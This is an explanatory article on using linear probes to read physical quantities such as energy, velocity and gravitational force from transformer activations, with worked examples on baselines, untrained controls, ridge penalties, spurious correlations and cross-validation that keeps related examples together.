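# Linear probes of transformer activations for physical quantities, and the baselines that give their scores meaning

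## What it means to read a physical quantity from a transformer

Linear probing tests what information a neural network's activations contain. A researcher runs a trained network on many examples, records its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and fits a linear regression that predicts a known quantity from them, such as the speed of a ball in a video or the mass of a jet of particles. If the regression predicts well on new examples, the quantity is *decodable* from those activations. The regression takes a few lines of code, but its score is much harder to interpret, because a regression on the network's input or on the activations of an untrained network may predict the quantity just as well.

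Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and in many models of video and particle collisions.

### From a physical input to a vector

A transformer takes its input as a sequence of *tokens*, the pieces into which its designers cut whatever the network is to process. In text, a token is a word or part of one. The network turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. Every token position thus carries a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*.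 Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)],

where h(0) is the embedding. The vector h(ℓ) at one token, for one input, is an *activation*. It may hold a hundred or so numbers in a small research model and tens of thousands in a large one. The individual numbers have no fixed meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. That is a good reason to look for a quantity in a weighted sum of all the numbers rather than in any one of them.

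What a token represents depends on the physics problem. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studies a transformer that classifies jets, the narrow sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, by whether a top quark produced them. Each token is a particle, with up to 200 per jet. It is described by seven numbers (two angular coordinates, the distance from the jet axis, and four logarithms of momentum or energy), which the network embeds in 128 dimensions. The network's design comes from *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging* (2022), and its inputs also include four numbers for every pair of particles. One of these is the logarithm of the pair's squared mass, so any mass later found in the activations has to be interpreted with that input in mind.

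*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) probes three video generators. In each, a separate network first compresses the clip, packing roughly four frames into one and shrinking height and width eightfold. The tokens are patches of this compressed clip, so a single token spans several moments in time and can contain some information about speed before the transformer processes it.

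Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, gave small transformers the position and velocity of an oscillating mass at successive times and trained them to predict the next pair. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave a language model trajectories as text, took the activation at the separator character just before the number it had to produce, and looked for components that correlate with energy. This test is cruder than a probe because it can miss a quantity spread over many components. The input can also be ordinary words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list work that recovered the latitude and longitude of places from language models' activations.

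### The linear probe and its score

A *linear probe* is the formula

y ≈ w·h + b,

where y is the quantity, h the activation, w a vector with one weight for each number in h, and b a constant. The researcher takes h at a single token or averages it over several, two options that the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets side by side. The fit, usually by ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), changes only w and b. The network stays frozen.

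Because h is a sum, w·h is a sum too, with one contribution from the embedding and one from each part of each layer. A good part of the score of a probe on the twentieth layer can therefore come from numbers that were already in the embedding.

Researchers keep the readout linear so that the probe itself can compute little. For physical systems, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument for linearity. It bounds the probe's expected error by two terms, the network's own error in predicting the dynamics and the curvature of those dynamics. A poor score may then mean that the network has learned little, or only that the dynamics are too curved for a linear readout.

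The usual score is R², one minus the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the target:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. Take five balls of 2 kg each, rolling at velocities from −2 to 2 metres per second. Their kinetic energy, ½mv², is then simply v². The mean energy is 2 joules, and the squared deviations from it add up to 14.

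| | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 | Ball 5 | Sum of squared errors | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity (m/s) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| True energy (J) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | | |
| Close predictions | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| The mean every time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| The truth plus 2 J | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 20 | −0.43 |

R² can be negative, which means that the predictions are worse than guessing the mean. In the bottom row, the readout's predictions rise and fall exactly with the energy, but a constant offset alone makes the score negative. In practice, researchers compute R² on held-out examples, which were not used in the fit, often by cross-validation, where each portion of the data is held out in turn.

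A probe's score also applies only to the set-up in which it was measured. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a place in the network, a definition of the quantity and a dataset. Results from video models support this. Kneifl and colleagues accurately predicted the speed of a rolling ball from the video generator Wan 2.1, whereas *RigidBench* (2026), by Swarnim Jain and Shangzhe Wu, reports that position and contact are easy to recover from Wan but that velocity is recovered only weakly. Jain and Wu tested for instantaneous velocity and used their own scenes, so the two results need not conflict, but the claim that "Wan represents speed" is too vague to be right or wrong.

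### Where probing came from

The standard early reference is *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each of many layers of image-recognition networks. It compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network without disturbing it. On one network, ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block. Barez and colleagues cite similar studies of language from 2015 onwards, which tested whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length.

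Alain and Bengio found that linear classifiers did better on deeper layers, even though each layer computes its output from its input and so can lose information about the image but never add any. They explained this apparent contradiction by distinguishing how much information a representation holds from how easy that information is to use. A printout of an image file's bytes holds at least as much information as the picture of a lion, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the picture.

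The same is true of physical quantities such as energy. The activations are a function of the input, so if one formula gives the energy from the activations, another gives it from the input. The network can only make the energy easier to extract.

Researchers probe models of physical systems mostly because outputs alone don't show how a model produces them. Video generators produce clips that look right but break physical law. Even when a clip gets the motion right, Kneifl and colleagues argue, watching it cannot settle whether the model represents the underlying quantities or reproduces patterns common in its training data. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether transformers handle an oscillator by a method that people would recognise or by some "alien physics". Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, hope that models which infer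 stable physical structure from video could help in fields such as climate science and fluid dynamics, where simulators are incomplete. Physical quantities also suit probing because a simulator can supply exact labels, such as the speed of every object in every frame, which are not available for a property like the sarcasm of a sentence.

### Three questions about one score

If a linear probe predicts energy with an R² of 0.95, the score shows only that a linear readout can predict energy from the activations. This is easy to confuse with two other questions, which the score doesn't settle. One is whether the network, or its training, made energy easier to predict, and the other is whether the network uses energy to produce its output.

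The five balls show how little a probe's score reveals about what the network contributed. The best linear fit from velocity to energy is flat at 2 joules, because the energies are the same on both sides of zero, and its R² is 0. Now suppose the velocity first passes through two simple, untrained neural network units, one that outputs v when v is positive and 0 otherwise, and one that does the same with −v. A regression on their outputs scores 0.92 on the same five balls, and any two random weights of opposite sign, with no offset, would give the same result. A regression on v² scores 1. A trained network that scored 0.95 would therefore be far above the linear baseline, but only 0.03 above the untrained units and below the regression on v².

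An *input baseline* fits the same regression to the network's input, or to simple features of it, and shows whether the quantity was linearly available before the network did anything. A *polynomial baseline* fits the regression to all products of the inputs up to a stated degree, and tests whether simple fixed algebra would do as well as the network. An *untrained control* applies the same probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights, and tests whether training made the difference. None of these comparisons shows whether the network uses the quantity. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

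Sometimes a quantity can be predicted much better from the network's activations than from its input. Gravity is invisible in a single frame of video, and Kneifl and colleagues could predict it from one frame of the clean compressed clip with an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12, depending on the model. They reached 0.41 to 0.81 from the activations at the same frame, so the transformer must have gathered information from other frames.

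In a study of arithmetic, the three questions have different answers for the same network. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, the digit that multiplies B^D. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The textbook method is to divide N by B^D, drop the fraction and take the remainder on division by B. The quotient N/B^D is therefore a natural quantity to look for inside the network, as momentum might be in a model of collisions. The networks were correct on 99.83% of unseen combinations of N and B. At the token for D, a linear probe predicted the quotient with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.50 for linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D.

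Darade and Thorat also probed copies of the network with their initial random weights, and found that much of the advantage over the raw inputs came from the architecture and the way the digits enter it rather than from learning to divide. The intermediate quantities of the textbook method were substantially decodable before training, in some cases nearly as well as after it. For the quotient at the token for D, training closed on average no more than about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

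Then they tested whether the output uses the quotient at the D token. While the network processed one prompt, they replaced what its output positions read from that token with what those positions would have read there in a different prompt. If the output depended on the quotient at that token, a replacement from a prompt with a different N should have changed the answer. Replacements from prompts with a different N or a different B never changed it, while those from prompts with a different D switched it in 99.84% of cases. The output was therefore using the digit position from that token but not the quotient. The network may still compute a quotient at the output positions, since Darade and Thorat did not analyze the final computation there.

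A network can also do its task without computing the quantity that a physicist expects. Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers of different sizes on sequences in which y = wx for some hidden w, which is the same problem as predicting an undamped oscillator's acceleration from its position. Given one pair (x₁, y₁) and a new x₂, a network can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or it can avoid computing w by multiplying x₂/x₁ by y₁. Their probes found w in the larger models and often missed it in the smaller ones. When they altered the activations to force w to 0.5, the outputs changed to match in 4 of the 25 models, partly matched in 5, and did not match in 16. The 16 failures do not show that those models ignore w, because a network may hold the same information in more than one place, as Barez and colleagues warn about a related test.

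## Choosing the quantity, the layer and the tokens

Before fitting a probe, a researcher has to choose a quantity, its mathematical form, and the layer and tokens to probe. A poor choice can make a high score uninformative or produce a low score for a quantity that the network represents well in another form.

### What makes a target informative

A probe for something the network receives as input shows very little, but whether a quantity counts as input depends on the model. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones. An older model of this kind, by Vafa and colleagues, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own randomly initialized vector. The model had to learn which bins were close together, so a probe for position tested something learned. The probe reached an R² of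 0.86, and Liu and colleagues argue that a map this imprecise makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force. Their own best transformers take the coordinates as plain numbers, so a probe for position would only return the input.

A simpler feature of the data can also be enough to predict the target. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compares V-JEPA, which encodes video clips as vectors, with SigLIP, which encodes still images. Probes for an object's direction of motion scored 98.8 on V-JEPA and 97.4 on SigLIP, because the object's position at the first time step was enough to predict its direction. Probes for the direction of time (whether the clip runs forwards or backwards) did separate the two encoders, scoring 80.8 on V-JEPA and 65.3 on SigLIP.

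The target quantity has to vary across the examples, and separately from other candidates. In the clips that Joseph and colleagues made for their study of video encoders, every ball has a mass of 1 kg, so a probe for momentum would be the same as a probe for velocity. In a second set of clips, a constant force accelerates each ball from rest for the same two-thirds of a second. Acceleration is then exactly proportional to the ball's average speed and to the distance it covers, so probes for the three would get identical scores. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders extract acceleration without first computing velocity, which may be true but can't be established with these clips.

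Ideally, rival accounts of what the network computes would point to different targets. Two studies of simple physical systems were built around this idea.

### Three ways to predict an oscillator

Kantamneni and colleagues define an *intermediate* as a quantity that a transformer uses in its computation but that is neither its input nor its output. They write the computation as

Y = g(X, I),

where X is the input, Y the output, g the method and I the intermediate. Anyone who proposes a method therefore also proposes a target for a probe.

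Their main system was a mass on a spring, which obeys

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0,

where x is the position, γ the damping and ω₀ the natural frequency. The same law says that the rates of change of position and velocity equal a 2×2 matrix A, containing ω₀ and γ, times the position and velocity themselves. The transformers received neither ω₀ nor the interval Δt between successive states, and both differed from one sequence to the next. Three textbook methods would predict the next state, and each needs a different matrix.

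| Method | How it obtains the next state | Intermediate | R² without damping | R² with damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Weighted sum of several earlier states and their rates of change | AΔt | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Taylor expansion | Latest state plus corrections in rising powers of AΔt | (AΔt)³ | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Matrix exponential | Latest state times one exact matrix | e^(AΔt) | 0.84 | 0.54 |

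Each score is the highest that Kantamneni and colleagues found for that method among 25 transformers. Without damping, all three intermediates are readable. A researcher who tested only the Taylor expansion could have reported an R² of 0.67 and concluded that the transformer uses that method.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the two lower scores are byproducts. The matrix exponential is itself a sum of powers,

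e^(AΔt) = 1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + …,

so an activation that holds it will also correlate with AΔt and (AΔt)³. To check, they built artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone. Probes for the other two intermediates scored about as well on these as on the real ones. They also replaced real activations with ones reconstructed from each intermediate. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 transformers still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for each of the other two.

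The damped case is much less clear. The interval Δt was at most a thirteenth of a period, compared with up to a whole period in the undamped case. Over such short steps the approximate methods are nearly as accurate as the exact one and their matrices are more alike, so a gap of 0.54 to 0.51 can hardly distinguish the methods. Probing can rank the listed methods, but the transformer may have used one that nobody listed. All three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the activations.

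### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu and colleagues considered two ways a transformer could predict a planet's motion. It could compute the gravitational force from the planet's recent positions and use it to predict the next one, as Newton would, or it could fit an ellipse to the whole path so far and continue along it, as Kepler would.

The Newtonian targets were the force's magnitude F and its components F_x and F_y. The Keplerian targets were half the length and half the width of the ellipse, a and b, and the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. This vector stays constant along an orbit. It points from the sun towards the planet's closest approach, and its length indicates how elongated the orbit is.

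They then varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the transformer can see. Newton's law needs only two.

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Increasing the context length thus shifts the transformers steadily from Newtonian to Keplerian representations. One figure caption in the appendix has this direction reversed by mistake; the main text and the appendix's discussion both match the direction given here. The long-context transformers also predicted more accurately, so accurate prediction was not evidence that a model had learned the force.

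The model that Liu and colleagues call Keplerian has an R² of 0.9 for the force, which would look like a success without the other row for comparison. Both sets of targets are available to both models because every orbit in the data has the same central mass. The force then depends only on the current position, and two successive positions a known time apart very nearly determine the whole ellipse. The experiment shows which quantities a linear probe can recover almost perfectly from each transformer's activations, but not that the transformer uses them to make its predictions.

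The appendix adds more targets, but some do not help to distinguish between the accounts. For instance, the unit vector between sun and planet is on both lists, as a direction in the ellipse and as the direction of the force.

### The form of the target

Suppose an activation holds a planet's distance r exactly and nothing else. At distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, a linear probe for r scores 1, while the best linear probe for the force, 1/r², scores 0.68. A moderate score for the force can therefore come from a network that represents only distance. Liu and colleagues guarded against misreading such a score by probing for r, r², 1/r, 1/r² and 1/r³ separately.

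Skewed targets cause a different problem. In that study, a planet's distance from the sun can range from 0.1 to 3.6 units, so the force ranges from about 0.08 to 100. A few close passes supply most of the variance, and R² mainly measures how well the probe does on them. Taking the logarithm fixes this, since errors then count as ratios. But log(1/r²) is just −2 log r, so probes for the logarithm of force and the logarithm of distance always get the same score, and comparing them can't show which of the two the network represents. Logarithms also turn products into sums, so if the input already consists of logarithms, as much of it does in the jet classifier described earlier, the logarithm of a product may be a linear function of the input.

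A regression on degrees treats directions of 359° and 1° as far apart, although they differ by only 2°. The usual remedy, which Joseph and colleagues adopted, is to predict the sine and cosine of the angle and convert them back to an angle.

Velocity can be expressed as two components, v_x and v_y, or as a speed and a direction. Joseph and colleagues tried both, on clips that combine eight evenly spaced directions with speeds of 1 to 7 metres per second. The choice affects the score. On these clips, a linear probe for speed scores 0 if the activation holds only v_x and v_y, because each speed occurs equally often in opposite directions. A probe for v_x scores 0.80 even if the activation holds only the sine and cosine of the direction. Most of a high score for "velocity" could therefore come from direction alone.

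Sometimes the researcher doesn't know which form to expect. In the task y = wx, a network might work with w, but it could also take the logarithm of w, or its square. Kantamneni and colleagues devised the *Taylor probe* for such cases. It looks for coefficients that make

a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ

as predictable as possible from a linear function of the activation. The method behind it, canonical correlation analysis, adjusts the weights on both sides at once until the two sums correlate as strongly as they can. As w was always between −0.75 and 0.75, a polynomial could approximate any smooth function of it.

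The 25 networks mostly represented w linearly, if they represented it at all. Three showed signs of representing its square, and higher powers added nothing notable. Squaring w loses its sign, so when Kantamneni and colleagues altered the activations of networks that appeared to represent the square, setting w to 0.5, the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5.

The extra freedom of a Taylor probe makes its score less specific. A Taylor probe for velocity would succeed on an activation that encodes only kinetic energy, since energy is proportional to velocity squared. Anyone who uses a Taylor probe should report the fitted coefficients along with the score.

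### Which layer to probe

Most studies probe many layers and plot the score against depth. Joseph and colleagues did this for three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and another video encoder, VideoMAE-v2. They first trained probes to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or a cube turn into a cone. On V-JEPA 2, accuracy jumped from near chance (50%) to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle third and fell towards the output, so the last layer would have been a poor default.

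The direction of motion became readable at the same depth as this judgment, while speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the early layers. Kneifl and colleagues cite the study as showing that speed and acceleration become accessible at one-third depth, but this is true only of the x and y components of velocity and acceleration. Probe scores for the components jump at the same depth as those for direction, as expected given how much of the components' variation direction can account for. A researcher could therefore use the same clips to report that motion is readable early or that it becomes readable a third of the way through the model, depending on the form of the target.

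Attention heads that concentrate on nearby patches of the video also appear at this depth, and there is evidence that this local attention matters for direction. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to patches within three positions in space and one step in time, in these layers only. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%.

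Other models have different profiles. In the video generator Wan, position and contact are readable from the first block, according to *RigidBench*, and Kneifl and colleagues found fairly flat profiles for the quantities they probed. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports a peak at layer 5 of a video model and calls it consistent with the one-third finding. Its probes for physical plausibility reached 70.1% there, but the peak is hard to interpret as a transition because they already reached 69.8% at layer 0, and that figure varied by 3.5 points between folds of the data.

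*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compares networks of different sizes by probing each at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its depth, which is layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 in one model and layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 in another. Four points give only a coarse profile. In the 24-layer V-JEPA 2, direction becomes readable from single patches between layers 7 and 8, but probing at these four depths would show only a change somewhere between layers 6 and 12. Probing every layer gives more detail, although reporting the best of many layers biases the score upwards.

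### Which tokens to read

In a language model, each token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The last token before the answer is a natural place to probe because its activation can draw on everything the model will use to answer. Kantamneni and colleagues instead fitted probes at every position in the sequence and averaged the scores.

In video encoders, every token can attend to every other, so no token is the obvious one to probe, and researchers often average the activations over all of them. This averaging is part of the readout, because a linear probe's output on the average equals the average of its outputs on each token, which can combine weak signals that no single token carries reliably.

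Joseph and colleagues found this in V-JEPA 2. In the early layers, information about direction was scattered across patches. A probe on the average of the patches already did moderately well there, but probes on single patches became reliable only about a third of the way up the network. From the same depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. Blocking attention to patches within seven positions lowered the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.93 for the probe on the average, but from 0.72 to 0.30 for probes on single patches. Someone who probed only the average would have concluded that this attention hardly mattered for direction.

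Averaging over all tokens can also hide the signal. If a small ball covers one token in a hundred, the other 99 contribute mostly noise, which is presumably why Kneifl and colleagues got better scores from the tokens on the object than from all of them. For quantities that change during a clip, they averaged over space but kept the time steps separate. They averaged over both only when the quantity was constant.

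### Searching single components for energy

Some studies skip the regression and look for individual numbers in the activation that track a quantity. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, gave the language model Qwen3 the trajectories of coupled springs and pendulums as text and asked it to continue them. They passed its activations through sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set, and correlated every feature with the system's energy. The best correlations were well above those with random values and were strongest in the middle of the network.

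The revised version, *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, applies the same search to the raw activations of Qwen3-14B. Each activation has 5,120 components, and Song and colleagues plot the 30 largest absolute correlations in each block. The data are 20 trajectories with 32 predicted steps each. Sparse features gave similar results. The correlations peaked at a similar relative depth in Qwen3 models of different sizes, but followed different patterns across depth in Gemma 3 and Ministral 3.

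The highest of thousands of correlations will be large even if none of the components is related to energy. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, call this the maximum spurious correlation. In their genetics example, 25 genes chosen from 47,292 measurements on 90 people reproduced the activity of another gene with a correlation of 0.92. They argue that such a figure means little until we know how high a correlation the same search would find in unrelated data.

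For a single best variable, the answer depends on how many variables were searched and how many examples there were. The table gives the median result when the target is pure noise and the components are independent of one another.

| Components searched | Best correlation, 20 independent examples | Best correlation, 640 independent examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 5,120 (one block) | 0.75 | 0.15 |
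| 56,320 (eleven blocks) | 0.81 | 0.17 |

The number of examples matters far more than the number of blocks. Twenty trajectories of 32 steps give 640 data points, but springs without friction conserve energy, so the total energy takes only 20 different values. How close the search comes to the left-hand column depends on how much the components vary between trajectories rather than within them. Real components are also correlated, which lowers these figures somewhat. A random baseline accounts for these effects only if it also stays constant within each trajectory. If Song and colleagues drew a new random value at every step, their baseline understates the score that chance can produce for total energy.

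Kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian (kinetic minus potential energy) change from step to step, so they are better targets. In the revised version, the Lagrangian gave the strongest correlations of the physical quantities. But total energy is constant, so the Lagrangian and kinetic energy rise and fall together within a trajectory, and a component that tracks one will largely track the other.

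Song and colleagues also tested whether the model's predictions depend on the features. Zeroing out the 1% of sparse features most correlated with energy made the predictions worse. A stricter test would also zero out equally many active features that don't correlate with energy, and compare how much the predictions worsen in each case.

A linear probe can score well by chance, just as the best component found by a search can. A regression with 5,120 weights and no penalty can fit almost any 640 target values perfectly, including random ones, so its score is meaningful only on examples that weren't used to fit it.

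## Fitting the regression and scoring it on unseen data

The score that a regression gets on its own training examples by chance depends on the number of dimensions and the number of examples. Suppose each of n examples has an activation of p random numbers, and an ordinary least-squares regression with an intercept predicts energy from them. Its average R² on those same examples is

p/(n − 1).

With 128 dimensions and 200 examples, that is 128/199, or 0.64, from pure noise.

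Once the regression has subtracted the mean, the n target values can vary in n − 1 independent directions. The p columns of noise span a random p-dimensional subspace of these directions, and the regression reproduces the part of the targets that lies in it, on average a share p/(n − 1) of their variance. *Connecting model-based and model-free approaches to linear least squares regression* (2018) derives the full distribution of this share, which holds for any fixed set of targets, however skewed. In the example its standard deviation is about 0.05, so an R² from 0.55 to 0.73 would be unremarkable. Real activations give the same average if the researcher shuffles the targets among the examples.

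| Dimensions | 200 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 5,120 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |

On new examples, the regression with 128 dimensions and 200 examples would score about −1.8, far worse than guessing the mean, because its weights turn fresh noise into large random predictions. The problem is worst when the number of features is close to the number of examples. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) simulates a regression on 100 examples while adding features. The error on new data rose to a sharp peak as the number of features approached 100, then fell again. With a well-chosen penalty on the weights, the error stayed fairly flat throughout.

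### The ridge penalty

Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where hᵢ is the activation for example i, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The constant usually carries no penalty, and centring the data (subtracting the mean from the targets and from every activation component) removes it from the problem. Let H be the matrix of centred activations, with n rows and p columns, and y the vector of centred targets. The solution is

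w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution when p exceeds n, because HᵀH then has no inverse. Any positive λ fixes that.

When there are more dimensions than examples, an equivalent formula is cheaper to compute:

w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The matrix to invert now has n rows and columns instead of p. For 640 activations of 5,120 numbers each, it shrinks from 5,120 × 5,120 to 640 × 640. The entries of HHᵀ are dot products between pairs of training activations, and in this form the prediction for a new activation is a weighted sum of its dot products with the training activations. A probe can therefore do well on a new example just because a very similar one was in the training set, which is a serious problem when the examples are frames of the same video.

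How much the penalty shrinks the fit depends on direction. The principal components of the activations are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. If dⱼ² is the sum of the squared centred activations along component j, ridge multiplies that component's least-squares contribution to the predictions by

dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ).

With 200 examples and λ = 200, a component with a variance of 10 keeps 91% of its contribution, one with a variance of 1 keeps half, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 9%.

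Ridge shrinks the low-variance components most, which is usually sensible because least squares estimates their weights least reliably. But a network may encode a quantity precisely along a direction in which its activations hardly vary. Suppose a single component encodes a ball's speed exactly. With 200 examples and λ = 200, a probe for speed scores 0.99 if that component has a variance of 10 but 0.17 if it has a variance of 0.1, even though the component determines the speed exactly in both cases. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) found such over-shrinking on three datasets, some of which had low-variance components that mattered for prediction. Principal component regression, which some researchers use instead of ridge, drops all components below a variance cut-off entirely.

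A fixed penalty can therefore distort a comparison between two networks. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed the image transformer DINOv3 and an untrained copy of it for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes.

| Penalty | Trained network, R² | Untrained network, R² | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
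| Chosen by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

The untrained network's activations had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the same penalty λ shrank its predictions much more. More than half of the apparent benefit of training came from the choice of λ. Standardising the activations (dividing each component by its standard deviation) removes differences in overall scale but not in how the variance is spread over directions, so each network, layer and baseline still needs its own λ.

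The effect of a given λ also depends on the number of examples, because dⱼ² is a sum over them. A penalty of 1 is thousands of times weaker, relative to the data, with 600,000 examples than with 200.

### When to leave the penalty out

Sometimes the researcher wants the direction w as well as the predictions. In *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues trained a transformer to compress molecules, written as strings of symbols, into 256 numbers and reconstruct them. They fitted linear probes for chemical properties such as polar surface area. Then they moved a molecule's 256 numbers along w, decoded the result into a new molecule and checked whether the property had increased.

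Elabid and colleagues used ordinary least squares to find each direction because ridge can rotate the weight vector w. The ridge penalty shrinks some components of w more than others, which turns it towards the directions in which the activations vary most. Shrinking all of w evenly would not have mattered, since they rescaled each direction to unit length before using it. Before rescaling, they divided each weight by the standard deviation of its component to return to the network's own coordinates, because they had fitted the probes to standardised activations.

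Least squares was a safe choice here because there were 635,522 training molecules for 256 weights. When Elabid and colleagues refitted the probes on 100 random resamples of the data, the directions barely changed for nearly all properties. With 200 examples and 128 dimensions, a least-squares direction could be mostly noise, and ridge might give the better steering direction even though it rotates the direction.

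Elabid and colleagues also report that ridge regression raised the mean R² over 14 properties from 0.707 to 0.741, and they attribute the gain to regularisation. But with that many examples, least squares loses less than 0.001 of R² to overfitting, so regularisation could hardly account for a gain of 0.034. The two sets of probes probably differed in some other way.

### Cross-validation step by step

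The training examples cannot supply the probe's score, and they cannot supply λ either, because the fit to them is always best with no penalty at all. *Nested cross-validation* handles both problems with one split inside another:

1. Divide the videos, trajectories or recordings into five folds, keeping each one whole. Set one fold aside for testing.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each activation component on the other four folds, and use them to standardise all five.
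3. Split the four training folds again, still keeping each video whole. For every candidate λ, fit the probe on one part and score it on the other.
4. Refit on all four training folds with the best λ, and predict the test fold.
5. Repeat with each of the other folds as the test fold, and compute R² from all the predictions together.

For the inner split, Kutluozen and colleagues tried penalties from 0.001 to 100,000, again with five folds. A wide range is useful because the best penalty can differ by orders of magnitude between networks. If the best penalty is at one end of the range, the range was too narrow.

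Hastie describes a shortcut for choosing λ. A single fit to all the training examples is enough to calculate the error each example would have had if the fit had excluded it. This error is the example's ordinary residual divided by 1 − rᵢ, where rᵢ measures how strongly the example's own target influences its prediction. RidgeCV, the standard ridge tool in the Python library scikit-learn, uses this shortcut by default. With video frames, the shortcut tends to select too weak a penalty because it leaves out one frame but keeps the nearly identical frames on either side.

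Step 2 is mostly a precaution, because the means and standard deviations of the activations contain no information about the targets. Using the targets before the split can inflate the score much more. Suppose a researcher takes 640 independent examples of noise with 5,120 components, selects the 30 components that correlate best with energy, and only then cross-validates a regression on those 30. The R² on "held-out" examples will be roughly 0.25, because the selection has already used their energies. To avoid this, the researcher has to repeat the selection inside each set of training folds.

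### Keeping related examples together

Splitting single frames or states at random is probably the easiest way to get a high score by mistake. For example, a dataset might have 20 trajectories of 32 states each, with constant energy within each trajectory, and the activations might contain only an arbitrary vector that identifies the trajectory and is unrelated to its energy. A linear probe with more than 20 dimensions can learn which energy goes with which vector. If the researcher splits the 640 states at random, nearly every test state has others from its own trajectory in the training set, and the probe scores 1. The score falls to about zero or less when whole trajectories are held out, because the probe has not seen their vectors in training.

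The group of examples kept together when splitting the data can include more than one file. Kutluozen and colleagues drew every scene in two visual styles, with objects in the same positions, and put both drawings in the same part of the split. Two camera views of one simulation should also go into the same fold, as should two simulations that differ only in the colour of the ball.

A single long recording has no natural groups, so the usual approach is to cut it into blocks of time. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) studied a transformer that predicts a radar signal from the motion of 53 markers on a walking person, and probed the transformer for each marker's velocity towards or away from the radar. Each example is a window of 256 frames that starts 32 frames after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share seven-eighths of their frames. Under a random split, almost every test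 window would overlap heavily with some training window.

Chen and colleagues used five folds that were contiguous in time, with a gap of eight windows between training and test data. Successive windows start 32 frames apart, so the gap covers 256 frames and no training window shares a frame with a test window. On this split, the probe could barely recover velocity at the input to the part of the network that compares moments in time (R² = 0.02). R² was at most 0.21 for any single attention head in the subnetwork they had identified, but 0.76 for those heads together.

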